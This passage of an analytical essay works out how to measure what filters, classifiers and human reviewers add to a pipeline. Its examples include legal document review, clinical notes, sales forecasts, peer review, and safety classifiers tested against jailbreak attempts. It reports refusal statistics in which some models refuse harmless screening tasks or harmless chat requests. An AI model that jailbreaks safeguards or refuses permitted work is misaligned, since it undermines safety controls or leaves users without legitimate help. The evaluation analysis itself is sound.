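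An evaluator can compare a pipeline with and without its final human reviewer by saving each draft and scoring it before and after her edits. An automated stage that comes before her, such as a filter, is harder to measure, because she would have to review the same drafts with and without the filter, each time as if she had never seen them.

Using a different person for each version avoids the problem of memory but introduces differences between people. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of faults and another catches 60%. If the better reviewer works without the filter and the other works with it, a filter that adds 5 points will seem to lower the catch rate by 5. The evaluator would need many reviewers, assigned at random, to average out these differences.

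Reviewers may also notice which version they have. Moutesidis acknowledges this risk for a software agent, whose instructions stated that the verification stage was off and which could have changed its behaviour in response. A human reviewer could probably tell within a few days that the worst drafts were no longer being blocked. A language model could replace the human reviewer in an ablation, but the evaluator would then be measuring how the filter affects that model's reviews, and would still need evidence that people respond in the same way.

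## Stages that remove outputs: what is gained and what is lost

A filter can't repair a bad output, so to judge the filter, an evaluator needs to know both how many bad outputs it stops and how many good ones it stops.

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, of which 20 are bad, and a filter blocks 25, of which 15 are bad. Users receive the other 75, including 5 bad ones. The filter lowers the bad share from 20% to 6.7%, but it also lowers the number of good outputs users receive from 80 to 70. Either number is easy to improve alone, because a filter that blocked everything would deliver no bad outputs and one that blocked nothing would lose no good ones.

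This filter removes 15 bad outputs and 10 good ones, or 1.5 bad outputs for each good one. If it blocked 25 outputs at random, it would remove about 5 bad and 20 good, or 0.25 bad outputs for each good one. Random blocking takes almost no effort, so a filter that can't beat it is useless. Even a filter that beats it easily may not be worth running. Losing 10 good outputs to stop 15 bad ones makes sense only if a bad output does at least two thirds as much harm as a good output does good. That is surely true of advice about medicines, but perhaps not of suggested titles for a blog post.

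The ratio also depends on how common bad outputs are. The filter stops 75% of bad outputs and 12.5% of good ones. If only 1 output in 1,000 were bad, the filter would stop 75 bad outputs and nearly 12,500 good ones in every 100,000, or about 167 good outputs for each bad one.

### What happens after a block

When a filter blocks an output, the pipeline can refuse the request, have the model try again, or refer the output to a person. The table shows how much this choice matters for the same filter and the same 100 requests.

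| Response to a block | Good outputs delivered | Bad outputs delivered | Requests with no output | Bad share of delivered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Refusal | 70 | 5 | 25 | 6.7% |
| One new attempt, then refusal | 87.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.7% |
| Referral to a person | 92 | 8 | 0 | 8% |

The third row assumes that second drafts are as good as first drafts and that the filter treats them the same way. The 25 new drafts then contain 20 good ones, of which 17.5 pass, so users receive 7.5 more good outputs than they would without the filter. This is probably optimistic, because the filter may have blocked the drafts for harder requests. If half the new drafts were bad, users would receive about 81 good outputs, and the bad share would be about 9%.

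In the last row, a person reads the 25 blocked outputs, releases the 10 good ones, repairs 12 of the 15 bad ones and lets the other 3 through by mistake. If she read all 100 outputs and repaired the same proportion of bad ones, users would receive 96 good outputs instead of 92. Reading only the blocked outputs therefore reduces her reading by three quarters, but users receive 4 fewer good outputs.

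A company can also vary how it responds to what a classifier flags. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier that gives a category and a confidence level with each verdict. An application might automatically block a request labeled as cyber-abuse with high confidence, but send an uncertain case of regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

Refusals also complicate scoring. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which language models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to screen 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%. An evaluator could exclude these refusals or count each one as a detection, and the choice changes the measured share of toxins detected by a factor of about ten. Counting refusals makes sense if the pipeline will block whatever the model refuses to screen.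 But a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a toxin, and with Sonnet 5 this policy would block more than a third of the harmless sequences.

### Precision, recall and the F-scores

*Precision* is the share of the items passed on that should have been passed on. *Recall* is the share of the items that should have been passed on that were. In the example of 100 outputs, the filter raises precision from 80% to 70/75 ≈ 93.3% and lowers recall from 100% to 70/80 = 87.5%. (Papers on safety classifiers often treat the bad items as the ones to find. By that convention the same filter has a precision of 15/25 = 60% and a recall of 15/20 = 75%.)

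Evaluators who want a single number often use an F-score. With P for precision and R for recall,

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Setting β to 1 gives *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which treats them equally. Setting it to 2 gives *F2*, which gives more weight to recall. The difference is clearer in terms of counts. If T is the number of good items passed on, B the number of bad items passed on, and L the number of good items lost, then

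F1 = 2T / (2T + B + L)

F2 = 5T / (5T + B + 4L)

F1 weights losing a good item and passing on a bad one equally, while F2 gives the lost good item four times the weight. In the example, the filter raises F1 from 0.889 to 0.903 but lowers F2 from 0.952 to 0.886, so whether its marginal contribution is positive or negative depends on the measure.

### Lawyers checking a classifier's selection

The same reversal occurs in a published dispute about legal documents. In American lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. A large company may have millions to search, so its lawyers label a few thousand as relevant or irrelevant and train software to score the rest, a method called *predictive coding*. Lawyers may then read the documents above a cut-off score and withhold any they think are irrelevant, so a human filter follows the automatic one.

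Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, studied a real case with more than 10 million documents. They set the cut-off so that the software would find 75% of the relevant documents. They took a random sample of 1,602 documents above the cut-off, of which the lawyers had kept 1,384 and rejected 218. Subject-matter experts reviewed the sample blind and judged that 57 of the 218 rejected documents were relevant. Keeling and colleagues concluded that the lawyers had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by 2.67 points.

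The article omits the experts' verdicts on the 1,384 documents that the lawyers kept, which are needed to calculate precision. The 96.4% seems to come from subtracting 57/1,602, or 3.56%, from 100%. But those 57 are relevant documents that the lawyers lost, so they reduce recall rather than precision, which depends on the irrelevant documents that the lawyers kept.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, pointed out the error and calculated the missing numbers. If 80.69% of the sample was relevant, it contained 1,293 relevant documents. Subtracting the 57 the lawyers removed leaves 1,236 relevant documents among the 1,384 they kept. Precision therefore rises from 80.69% to 89.31%, while recall falls from 75% to 71.69%.

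Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) acknowledged the mistake in a reply, also called *Humans Against the Machines*, and published the experts' verdicts:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the lawyers | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Rejected by the lawyers | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

The software's precision on this sample was 1,247/1,602 = 77.84%, lower than the 80.69% measured before the review began. With the lawyers, it was 1,190/1,384 = 85.98%. Recall fell from the assumed 75% to 0.75 × 1,190/1,247 = 71.57%. The lawyers added 8.14 points of precision, about half the gain claimed in the first article, and lost 3.43 points of recall.

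Keeling and colleagues argue that the gain is still worth the loss, and report that F1 rose from 0.764 to 0.782 (the published counts give 0.781). They don't report F2, but it follows from the same figures:

Software alone: 5 × 0.7784 × 0.75 / (4 × 0.7784 + 0.75) ≈ 0.756

Software and lawyers: 5 × 0.8598 × 0.7157 / (4 × 0.8598 + 0.7157) ≈ 0.741

So the lawyers' contribution is positive by F1 and negative by F2. The sign changes when β is about 1.4.

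The right measure depends partly on whose interests it serves. The side receiving documents mostly wants high recall, while the side handing them over wants high precision, because an irrelevant document may reveal something confidential. In their first article, Keeling and colleagues wrote that recall matters more than precision to attorneys, regulators and courts, and Grossman and Cormack quoted this against them. The reply puts more weight on precision and on the client who has to disclose the documents.

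The lawyers removed 161 irrelevant documents and 57 relevant ones, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. Removing documents at random would have given a ratio of about 0.28 to 1, so the lawyers were exercising judgement. If the sample represents the roughly 3.3 million documents above the cut-off, they withheld about 330,000 irrelevant documents and 120,000 relevant ones. Keeling and colleagues emphasise the irrelevant documents withheld, but the other side in the lawsuit might care more about the relevant ones.

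They also defend the review by citing the recall of everything the company finally handed over, which they estimate at 92.7%. They attribute much of the increase to a rule that required the company to include low-scoring documents that were attached to high-scoring ones or had high-scoring attachments. This shows that the output was better than the sample suggested, but not that the lawyers improved it, because the company could have applied the same rule without their review. The estimate also seems to count as lost only the documents that never reached the lawyers, and not the relevant ones that the lawyers rejected.

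Grossman and Cormack also object to the baseline. Their influential 2011 study compared technology-assisted review with lawyers reading every document. Keeling and colleagues compared a classifier with the same classifier followed by lawyers, so even a clearly better result with lawyers could not show that human review alone is better than software. Keeling and colleagues answer that hardly anyone reads every document now, and that they never claimed to prove the absolute superiority of human review. Their comparison suits a company deciding whether to add lawyers to its software, but it doesn't support the subtitle of their reply, "Still Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review".

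Both sides' calculations omit a useful baseline, the software alone with a higher cut-off score. Raising the cut-off would also have increased precision and reduced recall, without taking any of the lawyers' time. An evaluator could test whether reading the documents adds something by raising the cut-off until the software alone has a recall of 71.57%, then comparing its precision with the lawyers' 85.98%. The lawyers' precision might well be higher, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

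Precision and recall also count every relevant document equally, though most never matter in court. Keeling and colleagues looked at 1,015 documents from the same case that became exhibits. The software had scored 42% of them below 90 out of 100, so a cut-off that high would have lost many important documents. They take this as evidence that software can't reliably find the key documents. But they had trained it to identify relevant documents, not important ones, and they give no comparable figure for the lawyers.

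Grossman and Cormack also criticise the lack of confidence intervals and the use of a single case. The missing intervals are a small problem. If we treat the 75% as exact, the margin of error is about 1.3 points for the gain in precision and 0.9 points for the loss of recall. The use of a single case is more serious, because other lawyers working on another case could do much better or worse.

Both sides have professional interests in the question. Keeling is a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, Chhatwal is a lawyer at AT&T, and their two co-authors work for Ankura, a consultancy that advises on legal technology. Grossman runs a law and consulting firm that specialises in electronic documents, and she and Cormack invented Continuous Active Learning, a trademarked method of technology-assisted review. But Keeling and colleagues say they use predictive coding in almost all their cases.

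### Safety classifiers around language models

Developers face a similar trade-off when they put classifiers around a model to block dangerous help. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, warns that these classifiers both block harmless content and miss dangerous content, and that they can add delay and memory use. Developers can reduce one kind of error by adjusting the threshold for blocking, but this increases the other.

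*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of error and the computation required for a system designed to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output as it appears and can stop it partway through. The researchers trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

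Researchers first invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, then ran a random sample of the testers' prompts through four configurations. An attempt counted as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

| Configuration | Successful attempts | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% | |
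| Model with safety training | about 14% | about 2 points |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | about 12 points |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

The input classifier seems to contribute eight times as much as the output classifier, but this is partly because the stages were measured in the order they run, so the input classifier gets the credit for anything both would have stopped. The output classifier stopped three quarters of what was left. The success rate without any safeguards is surprisingly low. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the testers had often changed the meaning of the forbidden questions, so that even an unprotected model didn't give the forbidden answer.

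The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then built a version that needed less compute to block information about chemical weapons, and tested it on software-generated attempts to obtain that information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and 95% with them.

This version reduced the success rate by about 81 percentage points and the prototype reduced it by about 14, but most of that difference comes from the choice of test prompts. Before testing this version, the team discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the baseline success rate was 86%. The two results are very similar in relative terms, since each pair of classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that had got past the model's own training.

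To measure the loss, the team randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from ordinary use of Claude. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that is so few, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was more noticeable in chemistry, where a student's question can resemble a dangerous one. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%. These figures partly reflect how the team set the thresholds, which was to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms on other test sets below fixed limits.

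The 95% and the 0.38 points have different denominators, so the 0.38 points can represent more conversations. Suppose 10 in every million conversations are serious attempts to obtain this information. If the success rate falls from 86% to about 4%, the classifiers stop about 8 more of these attempts but cause 3,800 additional refusals. That trade-off may be worthwhile when the harm could be a chemical attack, but a company would be unlikely to accept it for a filter that catches rude jokes.

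*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), the paper on the successor system, reports that the earlier system's refusals and compute requirements limited its use. The main change is that a flagged exchange now goes to a stronger stage for a decision instead of being refused at once. The first stage is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, takes very little compute, and screens every exchange. It can raise many false alarms because most of them never reach the user as refusals. But like moderators who see only flagged posts, the stronger stage can't catch what the first one misses.

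Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives results for both systems:

| | First system | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 points more | 0.05% |
| Additional computation | 23.7% | about 1% |

The refusal rates come from traffic to different models, but the fall is large enough that the successor probably refuses fewer harmless requests. The first row's one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is reassuring, but it allows no such comparison because the testers did not make the same attempts on a model without the classifiers. The number also depends on how skilled and persistent the testers were. Sharma and colleagues reported that no tester found a jailbreak that worked across most of the forbidden questions,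 though Anthropic later wrote that one person found such a jailbreak for the first system in a bug bounty programme. Anthropic reports none so far for the successor.

Even the saving in computation depends on the baseline. Cunningham et al. report a 40-fold reduction relative to an intermediate version that ran a large classifier on every exchange, which Anthropic says needed 50% more computation. If that means 50% more than the first system's 23.7%, the intermediate version added about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%, close to the 1% in the table. A company with no classifiers should therefore expect its computing bill to rise slightly if it adds the newer system.

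### An AI filter for reviewers' comments

A filter on scientific peer review would mainly save readers' time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and three AI models of late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). A criticism counted as fully positive, called "good" here, if it was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

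For 53 of the papers, the team had three human and three AI reviews, from which it formed different kinds of panels. It then had another model, GPT-5.4, remove the comments it judged not to be good. The table gives averages per paper before and after filtering. The second and third columns of numbers are calculated from the published averages.

| Panel | All comments | Good comments | Good share | Good comments that only one reviewer raised |
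|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 → 11.8 | 11.2 → 6.5 | 43% → 55% | 3.9 → 1.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 → 11.0 | 9.9 → 6.3 | 46% → 57% | 3.9 → 2.2 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 → 10.2 | 8.7 → 6.1 | 51% → 60% | 3.5 → 2.1 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 → 9.4 | 7.5 → 5.9 | 59% → 63% | 1.8 → 1.2 |

For every panel, the filter raised the share of good comments and reduced their number. With three human reviewers, it removed 9.3 weak comments and 4.7 good ones per paper, or about 2 weak comments for each good one. Deleting comments at random would have removed 1.3 weak ones for each good one, because so many were weak. The filter is therefore only modestly better than chance by this measure, even though its ratio is higher than the 1.5 in the invented example. It lowers even F1, from about 0.61 to 0.57. An author willing to accept two weak comments to get one good one gains almost nothing from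 the filter.

Kim and colleagues also count the good comments that only one reviewer raised, as a share of all comments. They write that filtering raised this share for every panel, but their table shows that it fell from 14.2% to 12.8% for three AI reviewers. Those reviewers raised so many of the same points that each lost comment of this kind mattered more. Kim and colleagues recommend the filter when editors' or authors' time is scarce, but acknowledge that it removes too much when the aim is to give authors as much useful feedback as possible.

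Even before any filtering, the AI reviewers' comments overlapped more than the humans' did. A panel of three AI reviewers raised 3.1 distinct issues per paper (issues that only one panel member raised), while a panel of three humans raised 11.5. Part of the gap comes from the design, which limited each AI reviewer to five comments but set no limit for the humans. But distinct issues also made up a smaller share of the AI panel's comments, 24% against 45% for the human panel. In a separate test with an AI judge, raising the limit from 5 comments to 15 roughly doubled the number GPT-5.4 wrote, without lowering their precision. With a higher limit, the AI panel might therefore raise more than 3.1 distinct issues per paper.

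Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI reviewer left the number of good, distinct comments at 3.9 and reduced the total number of comments from 25.8 to 21.4. This change therefore saved some reading without the losses the filter caused. The value of some comments the filter discarded may also be a matter of opinion. Two scientists who rated the same comments agreed on their significance only 60% of the time, so a second expert might have discarded some of the same "good" comments.

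## Records from working pipelines

A hospital can save every version of a document and score the versions later, though it can't have the same clinicians review a draft again as if they had never seen it. These records cost little to collect and show reviewers doing their ordinary work. But because nobody designed the comparison, they cover only the configurations the organisation ran and the outcomes it observed.

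### Dictated clinical notes

Many American doctors dictate their notes. In one common arrangement, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, a professional transcriptionist corrects the text, and the doctor reviews and signs it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 such notes from 2016. A student wrote a reference transcript from each recording, and the team counted errors by comparing each saved version of the note with that transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. In one case, the software wrote "verapamil", a heart drug, instead of "Rapamune", a transplant drug.

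| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition text | 8,161 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 21 | 17 |

The number of clinically significant errors fell by 447 between the first and last versions. The transcriptionists account for 427 of that reduction (95.5%) and the physicians for 20 (4.5%), but this is running-order credit, which favours whoever works first. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the errors that reached them, and the physicians removed 49%. These are net figures, so a person who fixes three errors and types a new one gets credit for two.

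A hospital considering dropping its transcriptionists would need to know how well physicians correct the raw text, but no physician in the study reviewed it. If the physicians had removed the same 49% of the 468 raw errors, about 240 would have remained, and the transcriptionists' leave-one-out contribution would be 219 errors, about half their running-order credit. If the physicians had removed 95%, about 23 would have remained, and the transcriptionists' contribution would be only 2 or 3.

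It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. Some raw errors, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry, are so odd that a reader would probably notice them. But the average raw note had 38 errors in about 500 words, and a busy doctor might not correct them all. Some hospitals already use the shorter pipeline, in which doctors correct the software's text themselves, so a study there could supply the missing figure.

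The reference transcript is another problem, because the student who wrote it could see the transcriptionist's version. Suppose the student copied 20 of the transcriptionists' clinically significant errors into the reference, and the physicians had corrected 10 of them. The study would have missed all 20 errors in the transcriptionists' version and counted the 10 corrections as new errors. The true counts would be 61 errors after the transcriptionist and 21 after the physician, so the physicians would have reduced the number of errors by 40, not 20. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because the students replayed the recordings at different speeds and checked the notes against medical records.

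The comparison also measures only how faithfully a note follows the recording. If a doctor dictated the wrong dose and corrected it before signing, she made the note safer but no closer to what she had said. Zhou and colleagues recorded content that physicians added or removed separately from errors, so the 20 corrections don't include these changes. Some errors, however, were missed by everyone. One doctor prescribed oxycodone "PRN", meaning only as needed, and all three versions of the note omitted "PRN".

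These results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer software may make fewer errors, which would leave the transcriptionists less to correct, just as better machine translation left less for a correction stage to do.

### Sales forecasts that people adjusted

Forecasters have much larger records of this kind. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. The baseline was the software's forecast before anyone changed it. In three of the companies, people's adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

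*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an earlier account of the data by two members of the team (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), describes the companies as a retailer and makers of food, medicines and cleaning products. People adjusted 75% of the forecasts overall and 91% at the food company. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Across the manufacturers, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

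Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a large change only when they have a good reason, such as news of a lost customer, and make small ones partly to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people at review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early and accept the later ones unchanged as they tire. If so, a company can't assume that the forecasts people left alone needed no change.

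Saved versions also let an analyst test a rule that was never in place. At the companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales turned out lower than the software's original forecast. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if these companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The calculation keeps each downward adjustment and replaces each upward one with the software's forecast. It assumes that people would make the same downward adjustments under the new rule, but a sales manager who could no longer raise some forecasts might stop lowering others.

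Percentage errors also make upward adjustments look worse than they are. If a company forecasts 150 units and sells 100, the error is 50%. If it forecasts 100 and sells 150, the error is 33%, though the forecast missed by 50 units both times. Stock limits can also make downward adjustments look better than they are. If a manager cuts a forecast from 100 to 60, the shop may stock only 60, sell them all and record sales of 60. The lower forecast then looks perfect even if 100 customers wanted the product. Neither problem explains why so many upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin blame on optimism.

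The retailer shows how a poor choice of measure can mislead. Its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its staff were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out. A forecaster who raised 500 units to 550 for this reason had done nothing wrong, even if sales came to exactly 500. Judging these adjustments would require comparing the cost of unsold stock with the cost of empty shelves. The retailer had never made that comparison, so it is unclear whether the adjustments helped or hurt the business.

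In the later pooled analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes and colleagues applied one method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though this varied somewhat between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. The team found only weak evidence that people made good use of information the software lacked.

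The "just over half" figure doesn't show whether adjustment helps overall, because it counts every product equally, regardless of how much its error changed. If adjustments lowered the error by 1 point for 55 products and raised it by 3 points for the other 45, the average error would be 0.8 points higher. A company would also want to weight products by how much money their errors cost.

### The dispute over forecast value added

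Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, argues that the method is useful once, to shock overconfident managers, but wasteful as a routine. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, a company that sells supply-chain optimisation and promotes a different approach to forecasting. He mainly objects that the method can't show whether an adjustment worked because the person's reason was right, and he concludes that adjustments are only lucky or unlucky. For example, if marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, the slogan may have had nothing to do with it.

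A long record can show that an adjuster's success is unlikely to be luck. If each adjustment were equally likely to help or harm, the chance that at least 60 of 100 would help is about 3%, and the chance that at least 600 of 1,000 would is less than one in a billion. Products often rise and fall together, so a real analysis would need more data than these figures suggest. The company can benefit from an adjuster's work without knowing why she is usually right.

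A weaker form of the objection is sound. If the software always forecasts 10% too high and a manager always cuts its numbers by 10%, her value added is positive and isn't due to luck, but one line of code could make the same correction. This concern is more than theoretical, because in the pooled analysis an automatic correction for bias improved forecasts that people had already adjusted. A fairer baseline for the manager would be the software's forecast after such a correction.

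Doherty also objects that better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Joannes Vermorel, Lokad's chief executive, later gave the example of minimum order quantities. If a supplier sells only in batches of 1,000, a good forecast and a mediocre one may lead to the same order. Jeff Baker, who teaches supply-chain management at MIT and runs the firm Libra SCM, replied with an industry survey in which cutting forecast error by 1% saved companies millions of dollars per billion in revenue. The survey covered only eight companies, and an average saving doesn't show that any particular adjustment paid for itself. A company can find out by using the cost of the resulting decisions as its measure of quality and doing the same subtraction.

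Doherty is probably right about gaming. If a company judges departments by their value added, each department has a reason to make changes that look good, whether or not it has new information.

The journal Foresight printed five replies alongside his article, including Baker's *FVA: The Gold Standard for Collaborative Forecasting* and Sologubova's *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable* (2024). Stefan de Kok, who wrote another of the replies, *Using FVA the Right Way* (2024), had already criticized FVA in *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (2023). There he proposed changes to the formula and the error measure, and wanted analysts to separate errors that behave differently.

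Lokad hosted a debate between Baker and Vermorel in January 2025, with Doherty as moderator. Baker defended manual adjustments to forecasts, but only when people expect a substantial improvement, state their assumptions, and check a month later whether they were right. He cited the food company Kraft Heinz, which tracks how many forecasts its staff leave largely alone. Vermorel accepted that sales staff know useful things, but wanted them to tell the person who builds the forecasting model instead of overwriting the model's output.

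Both men would get rid of the small tweaks that did harm in the 2009 study, but they disagree about how a company should spend its experts' time. The usual calculation can't settle that, because it compares adjusted with unadjusted forecasts and so measures what the adjustments add to the current software. To test Vermorel's proposal, a company would need a baseline in which the same people spent the same hours improving the model.

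### Edits to AI-written clinic notes

Hospitals that use AI to write clinic notes rarely have a measure of results as clear as a sales figure, so they often record how much clinicians edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at UC Davis Health in California. The software listened to appointments and drafted 7,545 notes for 31 physicians. For 960 of the notes, the vendor supplied the percentage of words changed. The median was 9.0%, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

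Like the edit rates for replies to patients, these figures measure how much reviewers did, not what their review added. The physician at 69.3% may have seen patients whose conditions the software handled badly, and the one at 1.9% may have received excellent drafts or barely read them.

The vendor's formula counts the words added, replaced or deleted and divides the total by the length of the final note. If a physician adds 50 words about her examination to a 200-word draft, the formula gives 20%, though she kept every word the software wrote.

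The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. Of these, 18.0% left out something important enough to include, 11.5% contained something the software had made up, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The ear, nose and throat specialists found no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors, who did find errors, changed a median of 8.3%. The specialists seem to have been adding detail or changing the style more than correcting mistakes, though there were only three of them and the number of notes was small.

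Taylor and colleagues hadn't yet linked the ratings to the editing data, so it is unknown whether the physicians corrected the dangerous errors. If unedited drafts were as likely as others to contain a dangerous error, about 0.8% of all notes (0.149 × 0.053), or about 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record with that error uncorrected. The real number could be far lower if physicians mostly left good drafts alone, or higher if some edited the wording but missed the error.

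Edit records are more useful when they show what people change as well as how much. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues classified 713 edits to 200 notes at another Californian hospital. An edit could fall into several groups. Tests, procedures or orders accounted for 40.0% of edits, symptoms for 30.3% and medicines for 27.3%. Only 7.2% concerned tone or degree of certainty. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gave the epilepsy drug a usable dose.

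This makes it hard to dismiss clinicians' edits as matters of style. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages can't show how many drafts needed correction. They also classified the changes between draft and final note without establishing that each edit corrected an error. The coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the edits (an average kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

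### Human and AI scores at a conference

An evaluator with no direct measure of quality may use a later decision instead. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers for its 2026 meeting. A detector labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. People had submitted these through the ordinary process, so they were part of a working pipeline. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested how well the average human score and the average AI score predicted which papers the conference accepted.

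They used a measure called *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random. Then

AUC = P(accepted paper has the higher score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every accepted paper scored higher than every rejected one. The last two columns below are differences between the published figures.

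| Papers with at least | Number of papers | Human scores | AI scores | All scores | AI adds to human | Human adds to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 | 0.062 | 0.174 |
| Two reviews of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

In the larger group, human scores alone are 0.322 better than guessing and AI scores alone 0.210 better, but together they are only 0.384 better. The interaction is therefore −0.148, which means that much of what the two predict is the same. Averaging over both orders gives the human scores a Shapley value of 0.248 and the AI scores 0.136.

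Part of the human advantage comes from the larger number of human reviews. About four in five reviews at the conference were human, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap between human and AI scores shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047. The 0.062 that AI scores add is measured against having no extra reviews at all, so another human review might have added as much or more.

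A more serious problem is that the people who made the decisions had read the reviews. Suppose each paper gets one score from 1 to 6 from an expert and another from a die roll, all 36 combinations are equally common, and the conference accepts papers whose two scores total at least 8. The total predicts acceptance perfectly, with an AUC of 1, while either score alone has an AUC of 0.83. Subtracting the expert's AUC from the combined AUC suggests that the die adds 0.17, although the roll contains no information about the paper.

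The AUC therefore reflects both a review's quality and its influence on the decision. The AI scores may have predicted acceptance less well because they were less accurate, as Baumann and colleagues suggest, or because the decision-makers recognised some AI reviews and ignored them. The increase from 0.822 to 0.884 doesn't show that AI reviews improved the decisions, because they could have pushed some decisions in the wrong direction.

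Scores that the decision-makers never see would avoid this problem. Baumann and colleagues generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers, but compared the scores with those of human reviewers, not with later evidence of quality. The correlation was 0.15, about the same as the 0.14 between human reviewers of the same papers, though neither number is precise with so few papers. A conference could learn more by withholding a random selection of reviews and having an independent panel judge the same papers, although the panelists would also disagree with one another.

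### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even the widest comparison in the ICLR analysis covers only 14,174 of the 19,490 submissions, presumably because authors withdrew many of the others, perhaps after seeing poor scores. Filters create a similar gap when they block outputs. A company learns from complaints and corrections that some delivered outputs were bad, but it gets no complaints about good outputs that were blocked, because no customer saw them.

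Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 outputs, and 18 of the 900 delivered ones are bad. If 80 of the blocked outputs were also bad, the filter reduced the bad share from 9.8% to 2%. If only 10 were bad, it reduced the share from 2.8% to 2% and blocked 90 good outputs. The company's records of delivered outputs would look the same in both cases. If the company retrained the filter on those records alone, the training data would include none of the filter's false alarms.

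Code review has this problem too. Programmers submit changes, reviewers merge the ones they accept into the product, and the team may later revert a change that causes trouble. Suppose a team used to submit 100 changes a month, merge 80 and revert 2. With AI tools, it submits 200, merges 160 and reverts 4. The merge rate is still 80% and the revert rate still 2.5%, but review may have become better or worse. The submitted changes may have improved while reviewers became less careful, or got worse while reviewers caught more. The revert rate also excludes bad changes that programmers repair without reverting, and neither rate shows how many good changes reviewers rejected. Even if only the volume has changed, users now face twice as many faulty changes.

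### Audits, holdouts and outages

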